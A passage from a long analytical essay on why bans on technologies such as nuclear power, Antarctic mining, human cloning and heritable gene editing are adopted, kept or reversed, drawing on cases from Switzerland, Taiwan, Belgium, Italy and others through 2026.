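The right-wing People's Party, the Radical-Liberals and most of the Centre Party carried the change through the Senate against the Social Democrats, Greens and Green Liberals, and the House of Representatives approved it on 18 June 2026. Opponents needed 50,000 signatures by 8 October to force a referendum and handed in more than 131,800. Swiss citizens will vote on 28 February 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*, and the ban remains in force until then. In 2017, 58 per cent of voters approved the law that contains it. The signatures show that the opponents are well organised, but they do not show whether most voters still support the ban.

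Denmark took its first step on 15 May 2025, the same day as Belgium. Two thirds of Danish members of parliament backed a study of nuclear power, which their predecessors had ruled out forty years earlier, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear*. In January 2026 the energy ministry set the terms for examining small reactors and a possible end to the ban. Expensive gas is a weak explanation for this change. Wind, biofuels, solar power, waste and coal supplied about 97 per cent of Danish electricity in 2024, according to NDTV's *Denmark Considering Building Small Nuclear Reactors, Lifting Of 1985 Nuke Ban*. The minister's stated concern was that wind and sun "cannot stand alone".

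Sweden reversed its nuclear phase-out long before either fuel crisis. After a referendum in 1980, parliament planned to close every reactor by 2010, but only two had closed when it voted on 17 June 2010, by 174 to 172, to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. There was no war in Europe at the time, and Sweden burned very little gas for electricity. The decisive change came in 2009, when the Centre Party, which had long opposed nuclear power, accepted new reactors as part of a climate and energy deal with its coalition partners.

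The Swedish companies did not use their new freedom. Electricity was cheap in the following decade, the state taxed reactors, and between 2015 and 2020 the owners shut four of the ten running reactors, though no ban required them to. A right-wing government took office after the 2022 election and in 2023 adopted a plan for a dozen new reactors by 2045. On 15 June 2026 parliament removed bans on nuclear plants along several stretches of coast, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2026).

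### Germany, Taiwan and Austria

Germany went through with its nuclear exit. Its last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022, but the government let them run until mid-April 2023 because of the gas shortage. Around six in ten Germans told pollsters that month that closing them was wrong. The Christian Democrats, who had criticised the closure, returned to power in 2025, but their coalition agreement with the Social Democrats did not provide for a restart.

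In 2022 Belgium decided to keep two reactors for ten more years, while Germany kept its last three for only a few more months, although both governments included Greens and faced the same war and gas market. Part of the reason may be that Belgium had more to lose by closing its reactors. It got about half of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany's last three reactors supplied about 6 per cent. But Germany also had a much stronger anti-nuclear movement, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much the difference in potential losses mattered.

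Taiwan is an island and cannot import electricity from a neighbour. Nuclear power fell from 19 per cent of its energy mix in 2011 to zero, and fossil fuels replaced much of it. In 2025 gas supplied 47.8 per cent of its electricity and coal 35.4 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan could re-start No. 3 nuclear plant in 2028* (2026). A third of the gas came from Qatar through the Strait of Hormuz. At a parliamentary hearing in March 2026, a lawmaker cited a war game in which a Chinese blockade exhausted the island's gas in ten days.

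Taiwan's governing Democratic Progressive Party has opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986, and it wrote the goal of a "nuclear-free homeland" into an environmental law in 2002, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From "Nuclear-Free Homeland" to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). It closed the last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, on 17 May 2025. Days earlier, the opposition majority in parliament had changed the law to let reactors run for sixty years instead of forty. In November 2025 the government said that the state power company would draw up plans to reopen two plants. The blockade of Hormuz later strengthened the case for reopening them. By the end of August 2026, the company had paid over NT$70 billion (about $2.15 billion) more for gas than it would have at prewar prices, according to Liu (2026), in *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs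 boom*.

In August 2025, Taiwanese voters backed restarting the Maanshan nuclear plant by roughly 4.3 million votes to 1.5 million, but the referendum failed because too few people took part. The proposal needed about 5 million yes votes, and Swissinfo's *Taiwan* put turnout at about 30 per cent. On 28 November 2026, a second referendum, on abolishing the nuclear-free policy, passed by 7,434,677 votes to 4,557,768, according to preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026).

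The second proposal passed because it shared a date with local elections, which brought twice as many people to the polls. The share of yes votes fell from about 74 to 62 per cent, so the result does not appear to reflect a swing in opinion towards nuclear power after the Gulf crisis. In Business Standard's *Taiwan votes to end nuclear-free policy, opening door to nuclear power use* (2026), the political scientist Wei-hao Huang said he had seen little campaigning on the question and thought opposition supporters had carried it. The vote does not by itself restart any reactors. The regulator finished reviewing the restart plan for Maanshan in September 2026, but safety inspections remain, and the economics minister has named 2028 as the earliest date.

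Austria has kept its ban on nuclear power, although it bought about 80 per cent of its gas from Russia before the war in Ukraine. The ban is constitutional law, but the main parties also support it, so nobody has tested how hard it would be to repeal. Hydropower supplies more than half of Austria's electricity, which makes nuclear power less valuable there than in Taiwan.

### What changed before each decision

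The table puts the decisions in order of date.

| Decision | Fuel supply at the time | Who governed |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden allows replacement reactors, June 2010 | No crisis | Centre-right coalition, in office since 2006 |
| Belgium keeps two reactors, March 2022 | War in Ukraine, prices rising | Same coalition as before the war, including Greens |
| Germany closes its last three, April 2023 | Prices well below their peak | Coalition including Greens |
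| Belgium repeals its phase-out, May 2025 | About a tenth of the peak gas price | New coalition without Greens |
| Denmark orders a study, May 2025 | As in Belgium | Coalition led by Social Democrats |
| Taiwan plans to reopen two plants, November 2025 | No blockade yet | Anti-nuclear party, with an opposition majority in parliament |
| Swiss parliament lifts its ban, subject to a vote, June 2026 | Gulf crisis | Long-standing coalition of four parties |
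| Italy passes its nuclear law, September 2026 | Gulf crisis | Right-wing coalition, in office since 2022 |

The Gulf crisis of 2026 cannot have started any of these reversals, because the Belgian repeal, the Danish study, the Swiss proposal, the Italian bill and the Taiwanese plan all came before it. It may have added votes for the later steps, and it made gas more expensive for Belgium and Taiwan.

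The war in Ukraine raised energy prices across Europe, in Germany and Austria as much as in Belgium and Italy, so it cannot explain why some countries reversed course and others did not. The make-up of the government fits the pattern better. Parliaments in Sweden, Belgium, Switzerland and Italy all voted to lift a ban with mainly right-wing or centre-right votes. But voters chose the Belgian and Italian majorities after energy prices had risen, and in Belgium the crisis seems to have helped pro-nuclear parties win. Higher prices may therefore have contributed indirectly, by changing who governed. Taiwan also shows that an anti-nuclear party can change course without losing office.

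Climate targets and electricity demand are just as hard to separate. Governments that want to end oil and gas use plan for electric cars and heat pumps, so a stricter target raises forecast demand. Data centres add to demand regardless of climate policy. The Taiwanese and Italian governments both mentioned them, but neither relied on that argument alone. Public opinion could be a cause or a result. Some voters may have come to favour reactors because the parties they already supported did, and there are too few comparable polls to establish which came first.

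Eight countries are also too few to separate the possible causes. Six of these are the gas price, Gulf supply, climate targets, demand, public opinion and a change of government. If each is either present or absent, there are 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations, and eight countries can show at most eight of them. The countries are not independent, since they share fuel markets and their politicians watch what other countries do.

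Belgium's decision in March 2022 is the best single piece of evidence that a restraint can loosen without a change of government when the value forgone by keeping it rises. After Russia invaded Ukraine and gas prices rose, a government that included an anti-nuclear party gave two reactors ten more years. The coalition, parliament and climate targets were the same as before the invasion, and demand had not jumped in three weeks. However, fear of depending on Russia rose along with the gas price. The decision saved reactors that were already running but left the ban on new ones in place, as one would expect given the difference between running reactors and new ones.

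The later repeals have not yet led to any electricity generation. Of the reversals since 2022, only the Belgian postponement has kept reactors running past their closing date. Elsewhere, the new laws permit plants that may never be built. Swiss utilities, for example, show little interest in building one.

Spain may provide the next comparison. It plans to close its seven reactors by 2035, and the first, Almaraz 1, was due to close in 2027. Debate about the closures intensified after a nationwide blackout in April 2025, and that November Almaraz's owners asked to run both its reactors until June 2030. As in Belgium in 2022, the decision concerns reactors that are already operating.

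## Disasters and shocks that founded bans

A ban is easier to keep when states give up little by keeping it, but this does not explain why governments adopt one in a particular year. Antarctic oil was no more profitable in October 1991, when the treaty states banned mining, than in June 1988, when the same states agreed on rules for it. Between those dates, two ships ran aground and spilled oil, and two prime ministers turned against the rules. Accidents also feature in the usual histories of the nuclear exits.

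### From an accident to a law

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why only some of them change policy. According to Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field, and interest groups then try to widen the argument or contain it.

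An accident leads to a ban in roughly four steps. First, news of the accident draws attention to an issue people had ignored. Advocates then propose a remedy, often one they had drafted years earlier, and the accident gives them better arguments for it, as Birkland (2018) points out. Next, a decision-maker has to take up the proposal while the attention lasts. Finally, a vote creates a statute, treaty or agency that remains in place after news coverage ends.

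Public attention to a problem is usually brief. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a five-stage cycle in which only specialists know about a problem at first. Then the public discovers it with alarm and expects a quick solution, learns what the solution would cost, and gradually loses interest. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, though the institutions created at the peak usually survive. Peters and Hogwood (1985) checked this against government reorganisations and found that activity in a field peaked with public concern or just after it.

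A ban on something of little value has an advantage in the third stage, when people learn the cost. Keeping Antarctica closed, for example, did not make anyone pay more for fuel.

### How the Antarctic minerals convention collapsed

The 1988 minerals convention (CRAMRA) divided mining into three stages, which Waller (1989) describes in *Death of a Treaty*. A company could prospect without permission if its government gave nine months' notice. Before exploratory drilling could begin, a commission of the Consultative Parties had to agree by consensus to open the area. A committee of ten states, four with territorial claims in Antarctica and six without, then had to approve the company's plan by a two-thirds vote that included a majority of each group. Approval required at least three claimants and four others, so two claimants alone could block a project. Production required another two-thirds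 vote. Nobody could apply to drill until the parties had agreed on further rules about liability for damage.

Christopher Beeby, the New Zealand official who had chaired the negotiations, said this amounted to a "total and timeless prohibition" unless all the parties decided otherwise. Environmental groups replied that the text did not define "significant" damage. They also said the commission could ask a committee to reconsider a permit but could not cancel it.

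CRAMRA needed sixteen ratifications, including those of all seven states with territorial claims. Australia and France were both claimants, so either could stop it.

Australian doubts came before the oil spills. By November 1988 the treasurer, Paul Keating, was warning against signing, and his department objected on grounds of revenue and subsidies, not wildlife. On 28 January 1989 the Argentine supply ship Bahía Paraíso ran aground near an American research station on the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked about 600,000 litres of fuel. On 24 March the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled some 40 million litres of crude oil.

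France moved first, on 20 April, when Michel Rocard declared that it would not ratify the convention as it stood. *Convention de Wellington*, a government reply to a member of the Assemblée nationale, attributes the decision to objections from ecologists, above all the foundation of the undersea explorer Jacques Cousteau, and does not mention either spill. Cousteau had collected a million signatures. Rocard also had a party-political reason to listen, because his Socialist government was trying to win over the French Greens, who still refused an alliance. *La convergence impossible* lists the protection of Antarctica among the government's environmental measures.

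The Alaskan spill mattered more in Australia. It increased the pressure on Bob Hawke and prompted the opposition leader, John Howard, to publicly oppose signing the convention, according to The Strategist's *Antarctic environmental anniversary a reminder that diplomacy is key to regional security*. Hawke now faced opponents of the convention in both his cabinet and the opposition. On 13 May five Green independents won the balance of power in Tasmania's state parliament (seat count from The Point's *The Light on the Hill*). Australian voters rank candidates, and Labor later asked Green supporters to rank it second.

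Nine days after the Tasmanian election, the Australian cabinet refused to sign the convention. Hawke (1989), in *Transcript of Joint News Conference with Senator the Hon Gareth Evans QC*, said the spill in Alaska had strengthened a growing belief that governments must protect fragile environments. His foreign minister, Gareth Evans, added that France's position meant Australia would not be alone. Evans also said that Australia could not sign while declaring that it would veto every mine, because such a reservation would contradict the purpose of the convention. The environment minister, Graham Richardson, admitted that he had favoured signing, though only narrowly. In a later speech in Hobart, Hawke argued that no technology could eliminate the risk of an accident. He also denied acting for short-term electoral reasons, and may well have meant it, although the decision was politically convenient.

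The spills therefore helped the existing opposition to CRAMRA win. They also helped politicians overrule specialists. Hawke acted against his officials' advice, according to The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* (2016). The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones use the term policy monopoly for a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and who gets a say in it, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains. The diplomats and lawyers who had spent six years on CRAMRA lost something close to a policy monopoly in about a month.

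A single claimant could block the convention, but every Consultative Party had to agree before a ban could replace it. The British government told Parliament in July 1989 that it still intended to ratify (Hansard, 1989). By October, Italy, Belgium and India had joined France and Australia in opposing the convention (Los Angeles Times, *France Urges Antarctic ‘Nature Reserve’*). New Zealand, which had led the negotiations, set ratification aside in February 1990, and the US Congress later prohibited Americans from mining in Antarctica. Hawke (1991) welcomed a breakthrough at the Madrid talks on 30 April 1991, and the states adopted the ban that October, 28 months after his refusal. The convention, known as CRAMRA, received 19 signatures and no ratifications (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*).

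In a history of the episode based on Australian government records, Jackson (2023) concludes that nobody could have predicted or orchestrated the circumstances. But Greenpeace had already been calling for an alternative, a "world park" in Antarctica, before either ship ran aground.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and within days its fallout had reached Italy, where the government temporarily stopped sales of leafy vegetables. Italians can force a referendum to repeal a law but not to write one, so in November 1987 they voted on whether to repeal three provisions: the government's power to impose a nuclear site on an unwilling municipality, payments to municipalities that accepted one, and the state utility's right to take part in nuclear projects abroad. Between 72 and 81 per cent voted for repeal. The repeals did not outlaw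 reactors, but Italy abandoned nuclear power because its governments treated the result as a vote against nuclear power.

Germany had extended the lives of its reactors only a few months before a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. Within four days Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors offline. Later that month the Greens won the state of Baden-Württemberg, which her party had governed since 1953. In May the government's own reactor safety commission reported that German reactors were better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima had been. Parliament nevertheless voted by 513 to 79 on 30 June to phase out nuclear power. The danger from German reactors had not changed, but more people now thought such an accident possible in a rich, technically advanced country.

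In Italy, the Fukushima accident may have mattered more for turnout than for the 94 per cent vote against nuclear power. A repeal referendum is valid only if more than half the electorate votes, and none had reached that threshold since 1995. In June 2011 about 55 per cent voted, although questions on water privatisation and the prime minister's immunity from trial also drew voters. The Swiss government stopped work on applications for new plants three days after the tsunami and decided in May not to replace the country's reactors, but putting that decision into law took much longer.

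### Dolly, a shock without victims

The shock over Dolly the sheep came from the news itself, announced in February 1997, seven months after her birth. Focusing events normally cause harm, and the announcement injured nobody, but *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* also counts the disclosure of potential future harm among their effects, so Dolly fits in that sense. She was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and this low success rate made the idea of trying the method on women alarming.

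Within days President Clinton gave an advisory commission ninety days to report, and soon barred federal money for human cloning. The House of Representatives approved a ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate could not agree on whether a ban should also cover research cloning. The United States passed no statute, despite the shock, the attention it drew and several draft bills. European governments acted faster because they had finished a general convention on biomedicine in 1996 and could attach a cloning protocol to it.

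| Shock | What already existed | Legal result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Laws that voters could repeal | Italian referendum, November 1987 | 18 months |
| Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | "World park" proposal | Antarctic mining ban adopted, October 1991 | 30 months |
| Dolly, February 1997 | European biomedicine convention | Cloning protocol opened for signature, January 1998 | 11 months |
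| Fukushima, March 2011 | Germany's phase-out law of 2002 | German parliament's vote, June 2011 | Under 4 months |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | A referendum the courts had already approved | Italian vote, June 2011 | 3 months |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | No draft ban | Swiss ban on new plants in force, January 2018 | Nearly 7 years |

Decisions came fastest where a text or ballot was ready and a single parliament or electorate could decide. But the table includes only shocks that were followed by bans, so it cannot show how often shocks lead to bans.

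### Bans without accidents and accidents without bans

Austria rejected its finished reactor in a referendum on 5 November 1978, before any well-known accident at a civilian nuclear plant and almost five months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* describes a gradual process that included a public debate about waste and safety from the mid-1970s, local protests, the conservative People's Party withdrawing its support in 1977, and a call for a referendum from the governing Social Democrats' youth organisation. The result was 50.5 per cent against, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives with no objection to reactors a reason to vote no. The margin was so small that their votes alone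 could have decided the result.

Denmark dropped nuclear power in 1985, six years after Three Mile Island and a year before Chernobyl. The ban on commercial whaling did not follow a sudden accident either. Whalers reduced the Antarctic blue whale from more than 200,000 animals to a few hundred over about sixty years. In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling, but the whaling commission did not adopt a moratorium until 1982. A gradual decline can evidently lead to a ban, though in this case advocates had to keep pressing for it for a decade.

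Accidents usually do not lead to bans. About thirty countries had working reactors at the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, and Germany and Switzerland were almost the only ones to make a new decision that year to give up nuclear power. France kept using nuclear power after both Chernobyl and Fukushima. Even the countries where the accidents happened did not give it up for long. Ukraine's parliament stopped the construction of new reactors in 1990 but lifted the moratorium in 1993, when the country was short of electricity. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000. Japan took all its reactors offline after Fukushima but passed no ban, and it began restarting them in 2015.

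Countries that would lose less by banning a technology are more likely to ban it, whereas the amount of harm does not predict bans. France got around three quarters of its electricity from reactors in 2011 and Germany less than a quarter, while Italy had got only a few per cent in 1986. In the inequality, an accident raises R, because more people will blame a company for building a reactor. That can lead to a ban where V − S is small, but not where most of the country's electricity comes from reactors. Switzerland fits this pattern less well because it relied on reactors for about 40 per cent of its supply, but its ban covers only new plants.

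### Whether memory keeps a ban in force

The Antarctic ban has not weakened as memories of the 1989 spills have faded, which suggests that those memories do not sustain it. The treaty states reaffirmed the ban by consensus in 2016, as The Strategist reports, long after the spills had dropped out of the news. The cloning laws have also survived without any disaster to remember.

Italy looks more like a case of fading memory. In 2009, 22 years after the first referendum, its parliament voted to bring nuclear power back, but the Fukushima disaster came as a second shock before construction could begin. About 55 per cent of Italians supported next-generation plants in the June 2026 poll, with the strongest support among younger people who had no direct memory of Chernobyl, according to the Los Angeles Times.

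Generational turnover is too slow to explain this on its own. Someone who was eight at the time of Chernobyl in 1986 turned 48 in 2026, and about six in ten Italian adults are at least that old. Even if every younger adult supported new plants, they would account for only 40 of the 55 percentage points. At least a quarter of the people old enough to remember Chernobyl must therefore support them.

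The pace of the change is also a problem for the explanation. Support rose by about 20 points in five years, from about one third in 2021. Some 600,000 Italians reach eighteen each year and slightly more die, out of about 50 million adults, so roughly 6 per cent of the electorate turns over in five years. Even if every new voter were in favour and everyone who died had been against, support would rise by only about 6 points. Unless the different wording of the two polls accounts for most of the rise, many Italians changed their minds.

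Most Italians in their thirties can also remember Fukushima, so their views may have more to do with climate change or energy prices than with growing up without a nuclear accident. In Germany, the age pattern was reversed. When the last reactors closed in April 2023, adults under 35, all born after Chernobyl, were the only age group in which more people approved of the exit than opposed it.

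## Stigma and moral taboo

Nobody seems to have cloned a child, although a few customers would pay almost anything for it. Neither cheap substitutes nor the memory of a disaster can explain this. Perhaps nearly everyone with the skill thinks cloning a child is wrong, or fears what colleagues would say. Or perhaps cloning is still so dangerous that no competent doctor would try it. Either explanation would account for the absence of cloned children, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart.

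### Taboo, fear and indifference

People keep a taboo because they think the act is wrong, not only because they fear the consequences. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald applied this idea to nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) called the usual explanation, deterrence, in which states hold back because they expect retaliation, "either wrong or incomplete". Iraq, for example, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with if the United States had used them in 1991. Lack of interest does not explain the restraint either. Tannenwald's later book of the same title examines how American leaders considered using nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf, as well as in Japan, the only one of the four cases in which they used them.

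A sceptic could reply that powerful states simply benefit from a convention against these weapons, an argument Tannenwald herself sets out. There is also evidence that the public's aversion weakens when a nuclear weapon would be more effective, which would not happen if the taboo were strict. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans to imagine an attack on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear weapon when a conventional one would work equally well, but about half did when the nuclear weapon was twice as likely to succeed.

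Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International norm dynamics and political change*, describe how such prohibitions develop. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once enough have joined, usually at least a third of all states, a "cascade" begins, in which others follow because they want to look respectable. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop thinking of the rule as a choice, and professions teach it to their recruits.

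If people shun offenders when no law requires it, or still refuse to do something after it becomes safe and profitable, that is better evidence of a taboo than obedience alone. People also obey because they are afraid or have no wish to do the thing, so inferring a taboo from obedience alone would be circular.

### How disapproval reaches a laboratory

Cloning a child would take money, human eggs, surrogate mothers, a clinic and skilled embryologists, and disapproval can cut off each of them. Governments can withhold funding, as President Clinton did in 1997. Britain's fertility regulator said soon after Dolly's birth became public that cloning needed a licence and that it would issue none for treatment, according to *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning*. Medical journals usually ask for proof of ethical approval, so a scientist who cloned a child in secret to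 become famous might be unable to publish the result.

Colleagues' disapproval matters at least as much. Ian Wilmut, who led the team that made Dolly, and the biologist Rudolf Jaenisch wrote that they "would never be in favor of copying a person". The Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group that campaigns for limits on genetic technology, lists them among the opponents of reproductive cloning, along with forty Nobel laureates who said that no responsible scientist supports it. Sixty-three national science academies asked the United Nations to ban it worldwide but wanted research cloning to stay legal (Lorenzi, *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*). A young embryologist who joined a cloning clinic would give up any later job that depended on these people's references.

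Firms face a similar threat. Korzekwa guesses that if Pfizer had infected volunteers with Covid-19 in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, it would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived as a company. But when a small profession enforces a taboo, one respected member can break it. Climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, published a paper on it. Korzekwa reports that the number of geoengineering papers then rose more than twentyfold in two years. No scientist of similar standing has broken the taboo on reproductive cloning.

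### The laws and their gaps

Legislators moved more slowly than scientists. In the early 2000s, fewer than 30 of 191 states had outlawed reproductive cloning, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban*. The Center for Genetics and Society's undated *Human Cloning Policies* gives about 46. National rules and ratifications of the European cloning protocol now cover roughly 60 countries, slightly under a third of the world's states, though a few of these countries, such as India, have only guidelines. Scientists treat the matter as settled, but the cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink describe has not happened among governments.

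The protocol supplements the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine, known as the Oviedo Convention. The preamble of the *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* bases the ban on human dignity, on the grounds that deliberately creating genetically identical people would treat them as instruments. That objection would apply even if cloning were perfectly safe. By 2017, 23 of the council's 47 members had ratified the protocol (Langlois, *The global governance of human cloning*, 2017). Turkey ratified it that November (Council of Europe, *Chart of signatures and ratifications*, 2019).

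In the United States, the House of Representatives rejected a narrower ban on implanting cloned embryos in 2007, by 213 votes to 204. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* counts seven states that ban all human cloning and ten that ban only implantation, while more than half the states have no cloning law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over reproductive cloning in a 1998 letter and said it would refuse permission because of unresolved safety questions. Unlike the European objection, the FDA's would no longer apply if the method became safe.

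In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon became the first to derive stem cells from cloned human embryos. Oregon has no cloning law, so the state did not forbid the scientists best able to make such embryos from implanting one, but they made no attempt to produce a child.

Britain had a similar gap for less than three weeks. On 15 November 2001, a campaigner against embryo research persuaded the High Court that the existing fertility law did not cover cloned embryos. The ruling left reproductive cloning unregulated until a ban passed by Parliament took effect on 4 December.

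### Clonaid, Zavos and Antinori

Some people did try to clone a child, or said they had. Clonaid is a company tied to the Raelians, a religious movement whose members believe that extraterrestrials created humanity. In 2001 FDA inspectors visited its laboratory in West Virginia, where a father was paying to have his dead baby son cloned. The father ended the project that summer. On 27 December 2002 Clonaid's chief executive, Brigitte Boisselier, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. She promised genetic tests, but the company never let independent experts test the child. The journalist who had agreed to organise the tests said the story might be a hoax.

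Panayiotis Zavos, a reproductive physiologist in Kentucky, and Severino Antinori, an Italian gynaecologist, announced a joint plan in 2001 to clone children for infertile couples. Antinori claimed several cloned pregnancies from 2002 on but never produced a child or any data. Italian police arrested him in 2016 on an unrelated charge of taking a woman's eggs without her consent, and a court later convicted him. Zavos said in 2009 that he had placed eleven cloned embryos in four women, none of whom had a lasting pregnancy. He had also published a report of a four-cell cloned embryo in an andrology journal in 2006, so journals did not exclude him completely.

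Stigma evidently did not deter these three ventures. Clonaid's backers gained attention from the outrage, so R in the inequality may have been negative for them. But stigma probably kept away the skilled people they needed.

### Whether cloning is simply too dangerous

The Roslin scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep reconstructed 277 eggs, but only 29 developed far enough to be transferred into ewes, thirteen of which received them. Monkeys proved harder to clone, and it was 2018 before a team in Shanghai reported the first success using body cells, two healthy long-tailed macaques cloned from the cells of a fetus. Cells from adult monkeys also led to two births, but both infants soon died. This matters for human cloning because copying a living person would require cells taken after birth.

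Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, reported the births of five clones made from the cells of a sixteen-month-old macaque. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, tried to clone rhesus monkeys with and without a new technique, trophoblast replacement.

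| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 1996 | 29 | 13 | 1 |
| Long-tailed macaques, fetal cells, 2018 | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaques, adult cells, 2018 | 181 | 42 | 2, both died within two days |
| Long-tailed macaques, young adult's cells, 2019 | 325 | 65 | 5 |
| Rhesus monkeys, standard method, 2024 | 484 | 96 | 1, died within 23 hours |
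| Rhesus monkeys, replacement placenta, 2024 | 11 | 7 | 1, alive after two years |

At the 2019 rate, one birth takes 65 embryos and 13 surrogates. No clinic could offer a woman those odds, even without the miscarriages.

Liao and colleagues traced much of the failure to the placenta. The DNA in a body cell carries chemical marks that help switch genes on and off. The egg has to reset these marks, but in the cloned embryos it did so only partly. Cloned fetuses died most often around day 40 of pregnancy, while losses among fetuses from ordinary fertilisation peaked at about day 140. Some of the cloned fetuses' placentas were thick and full of calcium deposits. The researchers therefore replaced the inner cells of a fertilised embryo, which form the body, with those of a cloned embryo. The fertilised embryo's outer cells then formed most of the placenta.

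One birth from eleven transfers is a much higher rate than one from 484, but the true rate is hard to estimate from a single birth. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 41 per cent. The eleven embryos were also the survivors of a long procedure that started with 113. As a share of those 113, the success rate was 0.9 per cent, lower than the 1.5 per cent the 2019 team achieved in the other species.

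### Evidence that could separate the two

Low success rates have not always stopped doctors. Before and during the first IVF successes in the 1970s, Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe carried out 112 embryo transfers in England, which led to five pregnancies and two births. That birth rate, under 2 per cent, is about the same as for the cloned macaques. Edwards and Steptoe went ahead although many colleagues disapproved and the Medical Research Council refused to fund them. The comparison partly supports the taboo explanation, but the risks were different. Most of the IVF transfers never led to a pregnancy, whereas many cloned monkeys die in the womb or soon after birth, and a doctor could reasonably accept the first risk but not the second.

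Laws against human cloning give mixed evidence that moral objections, and not only safety concerns, kept them in force. In 2002 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended a ban on medical grounds alone and wanted it reconsidered within five years. Israel passed a temporary ban in 1999 and has kept extending it, most recently until 2028. Russia passed a temporary ban in 2002 but removed the time limit in 2010, long before anyone had cloned a monkey safely. Safety concerns alone would not have given its legislature a reason to remove the limit.

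In "solo reproduction", a technique related to cloning, one person would supply both egg and sperm, one of them grown in the laboratory from body cells. The child would face severe risks from inbreeding. *Solones, Solo Reproduction and Vice* points out that Australia and Singapore ban cloning by statute but not solo reproduction, because their definitions exempt embryos that come from an egg and a sperm. If safety had been the main concern, lawmakers should have covered both. However, solo reproduction is not yet possible in humans, and the legislators may never have heard of it.

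Much of the opposition to human cloning among specialists rests on safety. Langlois finds that supporters and opponents mostly agree that trying it now would be unethical because of the risks to mother and child. When UNESCO's bioethics committee debated a ban in 2011, some members doubted that the psychological burden on a clone justified one. According to BioEdge, the British bioethicist John Harris said that arguments against reproductive cloning fail unless they rest on safety. These specialists would presumably drop their opposition if cloning became safe, but the general public might not. Most Americans oppose reproductive cloning, and the Genetics and Public Policy Center's *Cloning* describes that majority as fairly steady over time, while opinion on research cloning shifted more.

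A survey could test this directly by copying the design of *Atomic Aversion*. Researchers would tell some respondents that a cloned baby has a one in three risk of serious defects and tell others that the risk is no higher than with IVF. If opposition hardly differed between the groups, danger could not be the main reason for it. A better test will be possible if cloned monkeys are one day born healthy as often as monkeys from IVF. If reputable clinics still refused to clone people, that would support the taboo explanation, and if they began to do so, that would weaken it.

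The danger of human cloning is enough for now to explain why good doctors do not offer it, but taboo better explains why almost no one is working to make it safe. The two also reinforce each other. Cloning a child is so dangerous that it would take a large, expert team, and taboo keeps such teams from forming, so the people willing to try lack the skills to succeed.

### Editing genes that children inherit

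Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. The rules against it look at least as strong as those against cloning. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention forbids it. A 2020 survey found relevant policies in 96 of 106 countries, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021). The Center for Genetics and Society's *Other Countries* says 70 nations prohibit it categorically.

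He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke the taboo on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father carried the virus, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the editing gave the family little added benefit. A third edited child was born in 2019.

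Colleagues condemned him within days, and his university dismissed him. *The CRISPR Journal* retracted an article he had written on the ethics of editing. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally, and it gave two colleagues lighter sentences. China had no specific offence at the time for implanting edited or cloned embryos. Since March 2021 its criminal code has made this punishable by up to seven years in prison in serious cases. He left prison in 2022 and returned to research.

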